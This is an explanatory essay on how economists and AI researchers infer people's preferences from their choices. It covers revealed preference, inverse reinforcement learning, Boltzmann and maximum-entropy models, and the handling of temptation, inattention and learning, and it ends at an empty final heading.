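# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when people cannot state their own needs

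## What does it mean to infer what people want from what they do?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants by observing what they do. Economists have practised it since the 1930s, mostly on shoppers, and computer scientists took it up around 2000 as a way to give machines goals. Rawat and Rust survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Inference is useful when a person cannot say what they want, or when the question is too hard for almost anyone to answer. For many other purposes, such as finding out whether a guest takes milk, asking is good enough.

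A woman who cycles to work can take a short road over a hill or a longer flat one. If asked how many extra minutes she would accept to avoid the hill, she would probably have no figure or make one up, but we can estimate it from the road she chooses each day. If she takes the flat road when it adds three minutes, and the hill when roadworks raise the difference to ten, then the most she would accept is between three and ten minutes. A few more weeks of observation would narrow the range. This inference assumes, among other things, that she knows how long each road takes and is choosing between them rather than following a habit.

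### Choosing, wanting, saying, benefiting and needing

A preference is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a person can rank one thing above another whether or not it is objectively better. This ranking may differ from what the person chooses, what they say, or what is good for them.

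What a person wants, says they want, chooses, needs and would benefit from can all differ. *Knowledge of Need* (McLeod, 2011) describes someone who is short of water but has a stomach injury, so drinking would be the wrong way to get it. Suppose this patient needs a drip but longs for cold water. He tells the nurse he wants nothing because she looks busy, then takes coffee from a passing trolley because it is nearest. A radio would also benefit him by taking his mind off his thirst, though he would come to no harm without one.

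That last contrast separates needs from mere benefits. A need here is something a person must have to avoid harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes such needs from those that depend wholly on some further aim, such as an arsonist's need for a match. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, ties needs to the quality of a person's life, which can depend on rent money or a friend in a way that it does not depend on a light for a cigarette. Unlike wants, needs do not require a mind, so a tree can need water.

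Even people who are well informed and thinking clearly can want things that don't benefit them. A voter may back a tax that will cost her money because she thinks it fair, without being mistaken about her own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences uses cases like this to argue that choices reflect everything a person cares about, including other people, traditions and justice, while welfare concerns only how that person's own life goes. It concludes that no single notion of preference can be tightly linked to both. A machine that learns from choices therefore learns what people pursue, which is not always what is good for them.

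Stated preferences, which people report in words or ratings, are also ambiguous. They might reflect people's privileged access to their own minds, or they might be just more behaviour, to be weighed like any other.

### Revealed preference

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should settle for ranking options, without claiming how much better one was than another. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person because of what that person chose. If she took x when she could have had y, the observer infers that she prefers x to y.

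Inferring preferences from choices works only if the choices do not contradict one another. The simplest test of this is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the axiom, a person who chooses x when y is available does not choose y on another occasion when x is available. A fuller version allows for ties. Two dinner guests illustrate the axiom, the second of whom, Erna, comes from the encyclopedia's entry.

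| On offer | Karl takes | Erna takes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, orange or nothing | Apple | Apple |
| Apple or nothing | Apple | Nothing |

Karl passes the test. Erna fails because she chose the apple over nothing when there was also an orange, but chose nothing over the apple when there wasn't. Without the orange, the apple was the last piece of fruit in the basket, and she was too polite to take it.

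Calling Erna irrational would be odd. One way to avoid it is to describe the options in more detail, so that "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different things. But an observer who can redescribe the options freely can make any pattern of choices look rational. To redescribe them correctly, he has to know what Erna notices and cares about, which is a fact about her mind.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, illustrate the same difficulty with an example. Someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A without looking inside either file, because she likes to take whatever is on top. An onlooker wrongly concludes that she prefers A to B. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must use some psychology to identify the options a person is choosing between,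 but argues that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. That seems a fair answer to the example of the files, where the real options were "top" and "bottom".

Rubinstein and Salant describe a man whose rule of thumb systematically leads him to choose whatever makes him least happy. His choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, so an economist who took them at face value would infer a consistent ranking that reverses his real one. This hardly matters if the aim is only to predict what he will do next, and "preference" can then serve as a name for the pattern in his choices, but anyone who wants to help him needs to know his real ranking.

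The weak axiom also compares choices only two at a time, so it can miss longer loops, in which someone takes a over b, b over c and then c over a. Sydney Afriat dealt with these loops in 1967 for records of purchases and prices. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, and a strict preference if the other was cheaper. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves Afriat's theorem that a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function can account for every purchase in a finite record if and only if the record has no loop containing a strict preference. "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is always better.

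A computer can check the condition quickly. Afriat proved that some function fits the purchases, but that function may not describe what the shopper wants. The result also relies on the assumption that more is better. Without that or a similar restriction, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any record fits a shopper who is indifferent between everything.

### Reward functions, policies and planners

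AI researchers adopted much of this approach. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how they did so and criticises it. Designers of recommender systems, for example, often assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding, which is a form of revealed preference.

In this research, a reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how much a person wants it. Economists call this utility. A policy describes what the person does in every situation. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, including any mistakes the person makes along the way.

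The cyclist has a reward function, a planner and a policy. Suppose that each minute of riding counts −1 for her and the hill counts −5. The hill road takes 12 minutes and the flat road 15, so the hill road scores −17 and the flat road −15. With a faultless planner, she would take the flat road both ways. But in the mornings she is half awake and takes the hill road out of habit, because she learned that route in her first week. Her reward function is the same morning and evening, but her planner is faulty, so her policy is "hill in the morning, flat in the evening".

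An observer sees only the policy. If he assumes that the planner is faultless, he will conclude that she enjoys climbing before nine o'clock. The man who always picks what makes him least happy is the extreme case. His reward function is ordinary, but his planner selects the worst option every time. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to estimate the reward function, so it has to start from some assumption about the planner.

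### Why people may be unable to state a need

When people cannot state their own needs, it is commonly because they have no insight into them, have conflicting wants, change over time, or lack either the means of speech or the capacity to make the decision.

The most familiar reason people cannot state their needs is lack of insight. A child who gets too little vitamin D can develop rickets without ever having felt a need for vitamin D. Philosophers who discuss the question have mostly held that people can feel their own needs, but McLeod argues that they feel only such things as thirst and pain, and infer their needs from these much as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The inference can go wrong, since some medicines cause thirst in people who need no water. If McLeod is right, people have no privileged access to their needs, and a well-informed observer is at no disadvantage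 in principle. People may, however, be directly aware of at least some of their wants.

However, knowing more about what people need does not settle who should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on needs gives the philosopher James Griffin's example of scholars choosing between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment serves their health, which is a need, while the library serves only a desire. It would still be strange to insist on the equipment if the scholars care more about the books.

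Conflicting wants are a different kind of obstacle, because the person may have no answer to report. A student may want both a well-paid career abroad and a life near her parents. Some conflicts like this disappear with more information or an afternoon's thought, but others may not. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If she has no settled ranking, her choices may vary from day to day, and observing more of them would not settle what counts as her preference.

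People's preferences also change, sometimes predictably. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If asked now about day 50, she will sincerely say that she plans to wait for the second apple. But if she is as impatient on day 50 as she is today, she will take the one. Age, habit and company also change people's tastes, more slowly. An old record of what someone did, like an old record of what they said, may therefore not reflect what they want now.

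Finally, some people cannot speak, or cannot make the decision in question. A baby who needs a clean nappy cannot say so. A person with advanced dementia may talk freely but lack decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand a choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. Someone almost completely paralysed by a stroke may have full capacity but no easy way to show it. An alternative to asking would help these people most, but they also tend to make few choices of their own, since others decide what they eat and when they go out. Their behaviour therefore gives an observer much less evidence than a shopper's or a cyclist's does.

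### Why not just copy the behaviour?

When designers have a good record of what someone does, the simplest approach is to have the machine imitate that behaviour. Researchers call this imitation learning, and it requires no assumptions about what the person wants or whether she is rational. It may be enough for routine tasks.

Copying the cyclist's past turns can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the council closes the flat road and opens a riverside path that takes 16 minutes. Her past turns don't show whether she would take the path, because she has never ridden it. Her reward function scores the path at −16 and the hill at −17, so she should take the path. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans*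 quotes with approval.

Economists have used the same reasoning on a national scale. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not tell from past behaviour alone what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same drivers would do under different taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions hold only if drivers' preferences stay the same when the taxes change. Google has tested this reasoning on the cyclist's problem with real travellers. Its researchers estimated from 110 million trips how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,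 and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The other reason to want preferences is to avoid repeating people's errors. A machine that copies the cyclist will send her over the hill every morning, because that is what she does, while one with her true reward function would suggest the flat road. This advantage is harder to get than the first, because the machine's designers have to find that reward function. If they estimate it from her rides and assume she never errs, they will interpret the morning turn as a preference for morning hills, and the machine will recommend the hill just as the copy did. To do better, they would have to know that the turn is a mistake, but her rides look the same whether it is or not.

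## How do machines infer preferences from choices?

To infer what someone wants, a machine needs a description of the choices that person faces. Most methods use a Markov decision process, which lists the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For the cyclist, the states are stretches of road and the actions are turns. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

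In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that maximises reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of it for control systems in 1964, before Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

### Searching for a reward function

Ng and Russell begin with the easiest case, in which there are only a few states, the observer knows the whole policy and the planner is faultless. Label whatever the person does in each state "action 1". Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action, and let R be the list of rewards for the states. As The Gradient sets out their result, the person's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action,

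(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward she can expect from each state onwards if she carries on as she does now. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ compares where her usual action takes her with where the alternative would. So the condition requires that she could never gain by departing from her policy for one step and then returning to it. Each line of it is a linear inequality, so a computer can find reward functions that satisfy it quickly.

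Unfortunately, too many rewards satisfy this condition. If every state has the same reward, the expected total is the same everywhere, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds whatever the person does. A reward of zero everywhere would explain the cyclist's route to work and any other route equally well. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they dealt with it by adding two rules of thumb, which pick out one answer but are not evidence about the person. Their algorithm favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards, so that most states end up with none.

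Real records usually contain a sample of trips rather than a whole policy. To work with such samples, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and hills. The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for the weights that put the observed trips' score as far above that policy's as possible. It then finds the best policy under those weights, adds it to the policies compared with the observed trips, and repeats the search.

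*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver trades one aim against another. If a machine's trips contain the same total of each feature as the expert's, they earn the same reward, whatever weight the expert gives each feature. The machine can therefore do as well as the expert without anyone learning what the expert wanted.

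### Allowing for inconsistent choices

People do not always choose the same thing. If someone takes A, then A again, then B from the same pair, a faultless planner can account for it only if A and B are worth exactly the same. The Boltzmann choice model is more forgiving. It assumes that people choose better options more often, and that the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

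where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to never making a mistake. With more than two options, the bottom of the fraction has a term for each.

Suppose an observer is considering two hypotheses, that A is worth 1 more than B to this person and that it is worth 1 less. He starts with even odds, sets β to 1, and then sees her choose A, A and B.

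| | A worth 1 more | A worth 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of choosing A each time | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of seeing A, A, B | 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144 | 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053 |
| Probability afterwards | 73% | 27% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which here divides 0.144 by the sum of 0.144 and 0.053. The choice of B cancels one of the choices of A, so the observer is as confident as he would be after a single A. If she had chosen A all three times, he would have been 95% confident. His confidence also depends on β. If he had assumed she was more reliable, with β at 2, the same three choices would have made him 88% confident.

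*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula for someone who settles for options that are good enough on average. The Boltzmann pattern is the most random of all the choice patterns that reach a given average value, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about how the person decides. Economists derived the same formula in a different way and interpret it differently.

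### The economists' version

In dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to study repeated choices, people take the best option given everything they see. Their choices are never random, but they depend partly on things the observer cannot see, such as a puddle or a friend at the corner. John Rust, who developed these models in the 1980s, represented these hidden factors by adding an unseen term to the value of each action. If the unseen terms follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the choices look to an outsider exactly like Boltzmann choices.

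Computer scientists developed maximum-entropy methods. Entropy measures how random a policy is. These methods select the most random policy that matches the feature totals in the record, so the result contains only patterns the data require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described one version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

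A neighbour of the cyclist rides between the same two places, taking the 15-minute flat road on eight days out of ten and the 12-minute hill road on the other two. Suppose the reward is −1 a minute and the algorithm starts with an estimate of −3 for the hill. Both roads then score −15, so the model predicts that he takes the hill road on half of his trips, but he takes it on only a fifth. The algorithm lowers its estimate for the hill until the prediction matches his record, which happens at about −4.4. The hill road then scores 1.4 less than the flat one, and the Boltzmann formula gives four flat trips for every hilly one.

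A real road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. At each junction it combines the values of the possible turns into a single value for the junction, using the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. If two turns are worth −15 and −17, the junction is worth about −14.9, slightly more than the better turn, because the traveller sometimes chooses the other one. The algorithm then works forwards to predict how often the traveller will use each road, and adjusts the weights.

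Rawat and Rust show that the calculation is nearly identical to the one in dynamic discrete choice. Under the economists' assumptions about the unseen terms, both methods produce the same choice probabilities, and the weights that match the feature totals also make the observed choices most probable. Each field spent years developing techniques the other could have used.

Researchers still disagree about where the randomness comes from. An early Bayesian method by Ramachandran and Amir treats it as the person's error. Maximum-entropy models add a bonus for acting unpredictably, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should want that. Economists attribute it to factors the observer cannot see. The formula fits the neighbour's record equally well whether his two hilly days were lapses or days when he wanted the exercise.

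### Which ambiguities matter

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but the differences between them do not always matter. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every Boltzmann probability unchanged, as does adding the same amount to the reward of every option in a choice. These changes are like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a machine helping one person would give the same advice on either scale. It would need to put both people's rewards on a common scale before weighing one person's wants against another's.

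Other differences show up when circumstances change. The neighbour's record fits values of −1 a minute and −4.4 for the hill, but it fits −2 a minute and −7.4 for the hill equally well, because the gap between the two roads is 1.4 either way. The first pair makes avoiding the hill worth 4.4 minutes to him, and the second 3.7. More rides on the same roads would not show which pair is right. But if roadworks added two minutes to the flat road, the first pair predicts that he would take the hill on 65% of days, and the second on 93%, so a few weeks of roadworks would probably be enough to tell.

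A less obvious ambiguity is called reward shaping. Suppose a reward function adds 3 points for every turn leading to the bakery corner and subtracts 3 points for riding away from it. The points cancel over a whole trip, so they do not affect behaviour. If the council then diverts one of those turns so that it no longer reaches the bakery, a machine using this reward function will still add 3 points for the turn but never subtract them, so it will recommend the turn for no good reason. Ng and his colleagues described these harmless-looking changes to reward functions in 1999.

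Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This "reward function" fits the behaviour perfectly, but it is only a copy of that behaviour and has all the weaknesses of copying.

Observing people in more than one environment removes much of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. This result holds only if the rewards are the same in both environments and the observer already has a correct model of how people plan. Adding environments therefore does not solve the harder problem of distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

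When a second environment isn't available, economists often fix the reward of one action in advance. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied people reading serial fiction. A reader may continue because the current chapter is good or because she hopes the next one will be, and her behaviour alone does not show which. The researchers assumed that a reader who gives up a story gets zero reward from it from then on, which let them separate enjoyment from anticipation. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the recorded choices perfectly and still make wrong predictions.

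In 2018, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The robot trained to match demonstrations without separating reward from circumstances could not move properly. The other method included a term designed to absorb reward shaping, and the robot trained that way learned a new way to crawl. That method's mathematical guarantee covers only environments without chance and rewards that depend on the agent's state rather than its actions.

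Evidence from people is also encouraging. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments, including one by Lee and colleagues, in which researchers estimated preferences from an untreated group alone and then accurately predicted how a treated group would change its behaviour. This is among the most demanding tests of whether a model has captured more than a habit.

Using any of these methods also requires knowing what people believe. Someone who takes the hill because she wrongly thinks the flat road is closed may hate hills. Most methods assume that people are right about what their actions will do. Where the reward is obvious, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in, and concluded that the players served suboptimally because they had distorted beliefs about their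 serves. Cognitive scientists have tried to infer beliefs and wants together, but each action then has more possible explanations.

### Google Maps

The largest published application is the Google study of route choice, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023). It used 110 million trips by drivers and by riders of mopeds and scooters. The road network had about 200 million states. The reward function had 360 million parameters, most of which were adjustments for individual pieces of road. The rest belonged to a neural network that took account of travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and similar features.

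The improvement of 16 to 24 percent in "route quality" is an increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The researchers represented Google's existing approach as choosing the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, that approach matched 42.8% of car trips and the new system matched 49.6%, about 16% more. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers and comes from a smaller test in nine metropolitan areas.

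The study measured how well the system predicts routes, not whether travellers liked them. If a driver missed her turning, a system that predicted the mistake would score better than one that suggested the road she meant to take. The trips also came from people using the app for directions, so earlier recommendations had presumably influenced many of the routes. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops and other signs of trouble, but they accept that the system will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

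Much of the improvement came from the separate adjustments for each piece of road. In the nine test areas, the older approach matched 42.7% of car trips, a simple weighted sum of features matched 45.5%, and the full system matched 50.3%. Some of these adjustments may capture things that no listed feature does, such as a pleasant view. Others correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned to give it a large bonus, which corrects the error but doesn't show that drivers especially like the road.

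The most accurate version assumed that travellers weigh all the possibilities for the next ten steps and follow the best route after that. The researchers suggest that people may really plan in this mixed way, though the gain in accuracy over the next best method was only 0.4% for cars. This version also trained 70% faster than a standard maximum-entropy method.

### Words and corrections as choices

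Besides the routes they choose, people give evidence of their preferences when they give instructions, push a robot's arm aside, or switch the machine off. Jeon and colleagues argue that a machine can treat all of these as choices and apply the Boltzmann formula to each. To do this, the machine needs to know which options the person had and what behaviour of its own each option corresponds to.

In a comparison, the options are easy to identify because a person sees two possible movements and picks one. In a demonstration, the options are all the movements she could have made, so a single demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than a single comparison. When she pushes a robot's arm, the options are all the pushes she could have given, and each push represents a smoothly altered version of the path the arm was following.

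When a person switches a robot off, the robot can learn something about her preferences as well as obey the command. She could have let it carry on. Everything up to that moment would have been the same either way, so she was choosing between the robot staying still and whatever it was going to do next. The robot can infer that what it was going to do was probably bad, and avoid it in future without anyone having to switch it off.

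Words work in a similar way. "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, but it corresponds to the set of routes that avoid the water. A person is more likely to say it when those routes are better on average than the routes that match the other things she might have said. On this account, stated preferences are the same kind of evidence as a push or a turn in the road, although a sentence can often rule out more than either. Even the state of a room is evidence, since shoes lined up by a door suggest that someone cared enough to line them up.

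The main risk is that the machine's model misrepresents the options a person had. If a robot's model wrongly includes harder pushes among its owner's options, the robot will interpret a gentle push as mild disapproval, when her arm may be too weak to push harder. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is greatest when the options are implicit, because nobody has written them down. People who are frail or cannot speak are especially exposed to this error because they have fewer options than a designer is likely to assume.

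### Learning while helping

In the methods described so far, the machine watches first and acts later. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with this. First, a machine that adopted a person's reward function as its own would, after watching her make coffee, try to get coffee for itself. The solution is to give it the fixed aim of maximising her reward, while it starts out uncertain what that reward is. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She would teach the machine more by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare beans.

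"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the situation as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows her reward function. The robot has only a probability for each possible reward function, and updates these probabilities as it sees what she does. Both players receive the same payoff, her reward, which gives her an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn without separate instructions to do either.

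In one small example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. A robot initially knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples to paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers only that θ is below a half, guesses that it is around 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she hardly minds which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains about 4 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as an expert would when alone is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it. Designers should therefore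 expect people to behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them.

An uncertain robot can also ask questions, or try something and watch the response, but its advantage over a passive observer depends on how well the person can teach. The game assumes that the person fully knows her own θ and that θ never changes. Many of the people who most need this kind of help do not know what they want or cannot show it.

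*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing the reward function to change over time. Even with a fixed reward function, someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Allowing changes adds to this ambiguity because a different reward function could apply at every step. The method looks for the explanation with the fewest changes, which is sensible if people's wants shift rarely and abruptly, as they might after starting a new job, but less so if they change gradually.

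In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer reward functions from several imperfect demonstrators who share an aim, without needing an expert. They set a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The method then rules out any reward function under which a demonstrator would fall short by more than his limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining candidates. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can narrow to reward functions that favour the best behaviour, even though no demonstrator comes close to it. This guarantee holds only if the limits are correct, and someone has to supply them before the method can begin.

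## How can a machine allow for people's mistakes?

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices. If a person's mistakes follow a pattern, they do not cancel out, and a machine using this model will treat them as evidence of what the person wants.

The cyclist takes the hill road every morning out of habit and the flat road every evening, so she rides over the hill on half of her trips. Under a Boltzmann model that ignores the time of day, this even split implies that the two roads are worth the same to her. If each minute of travel is worth −1, the model's estimate for the hill is −3, but the true value is −5. Another year of the same rides would reduce the uncertainty around −3 without correcting the error.

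Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can be wrong about what she values and still predict her smoking correctly nearly every day, so its accuracy does not reveal the mistake. The researchers describe how two kinds of error arise, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and have the machine infer a person's errors and preferences together.

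### Temptation

Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, γ. If two options both move a month further away, their values shrink in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k at 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, but delaying it from day 50 to day 51 reduces its value by only about 2%. A person who takes one apple today over two tomorrow can therefore still plan to choose two apples on day 51 over one on day 50.

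Evans and colleagues imagined Alice, whose shortest route to a vegetarian café runs past a donut shop. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her and the café meal 10, k is 1, and the café is two steps beyond the donut shop.

| Steps to the donut shop | Donut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.0 | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0 |
| 0 | 6 ÷ 1 = 6.0 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 |

Alice sets out for the café, starts to waver two steps from the donut shop, and goes in when she reaches the door.

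An observer sees only her path, which no fixed ranking explains well. The donut shop has another branch nearer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone there. If she had wanted the café all along, she would have kept walking. Either she behaves very erratically or she is what economists call a naive planner, who expects to weigh things later as she does now. If she is a naive planner, the café must be worth more to her than the donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut.

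Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated planner who foresees her own change of mind, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Without that route, she would go straight to the nearer branch, unless the café was worth enough for her to trust herself to walk past the donut shop. A café meal worth 20, for instance, would score 6.7 at the donut shop's door, which would be enough.

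The machine draws these conclusions by considering many possible people. Each has particular wants, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and is either consistent, naive or sophisticated. The machine works out how likely each would be to take the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule. It may end up with several explanations. For example, Beth's detour passes a noodle shop, and if the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

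In one example, a person eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as an accident. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because she took the same detour as Beth to get there, which makes little sense unless she was avoiding the donut shop.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. Of 50 people who saw the three visits, 54% (±7 points) thought that the walker preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split. Other comparisons were clearer. When 120 people knew that the walker usually liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. People without this background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference,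 and the model favoured the same explanations. This shows that the machine interprets behaviour much as people do. The study could not test whether either interpretation was right, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check.

Even a correct model of temptation can leave a person's wants uncertain. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. The first column below gives the values they assign her, and the second gives values for a different person who would behave the same way. Both people are naive planners with k = 1.

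| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Benefits one step later | 30 | 1 |

At the front desk, the first person's plan to join and exercise scores −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once inside, exercising scores −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. The second person joins because she values membership itself at 1, and she also goes home because exercising scores −1 for her. Since their scores match at every choice, they would also make random mistakes equally often, and nobody could tell them apart from a record of their visits. But a friend should encourage the first to exercise, because she would gain 13 in total from joining and exercising, and should leave the second alone.

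Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter leaves her reward function too ambiguous to show what she would do if she discounted exponentially, which is often what a helper most wants to know.

### Overlooking things

People also make mistakes because they do not notice everything. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who plan well but from a simplified picture of the road. Each driver attends to a few objects, weighing their usefulness for planning against the effort of keeping them in mind. Habit also affects the choice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would look out for.

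The researchers first used a small grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. A driver gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty but could make the car slip sideways into something else. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and tried to infer those habits from 125 drives each. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving reveals little about those habits.

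They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice as one who likes it. They let the algorithm add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, and adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor, but it still could not reproduce the behaviour caused by overlooking ice. The original driver crossed two icy gaps about equally often, whereas the imitation mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

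In a more realistic simulator with ten scenes from real traffic, the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. However, it inferred only what the drivers overlooked, and assumed that the machine already knew what they wanted. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to infer both at once and to test the method on real drivers.

### People who are still finding out what they like

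Someone new to films may watch a few comedies and documentaries before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices do not reflect her settled tastes, even though they are not errors of reasoning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what a machine could infer from watching such a person learn.

They measure her progress by her regret, which here means the total reward she has missed by not always choosing the best option. Suppose a thriller is worth 8 to her and a comedy 5. If 20 of her first 100 films are comedies, her regret is 60, an average of 0.6 a film. If she watches only 10 comedies among the next 900, her regret rises to 90, but the average falls to 0.09. A no-regret learner is someone whose average regret shrinks towards zero as she keeps choosing.

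If a person's average regret approaches zero over time, a machine can learn what she likes best by guessing that her favourite is whatever she chose last time. Each guess is only as bad as her previous choice, so the machine's average error also approaches zero.

The machine cannot recover the rest of the person's reward function. Suppose a man orders lasagne every time he visits a restaurant. He may love lasagne and dislike everything else, or he may like all the dishes equally. In both cases he places the same orders and has zero regret. If the kitchen runs out of lasagne, the machine has no basis for suggesting another dish.

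A machine can learn more from someone who settles into Boltzmann choices, because she still chooses worse options sometimes, and does so less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the machine can then recover her whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting her choices, provided that her estimates of what she likes become accurate and she keeps trying every option. They point out that real people, with limited powers of reasoning, may not fit this description.

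### When mistakes help

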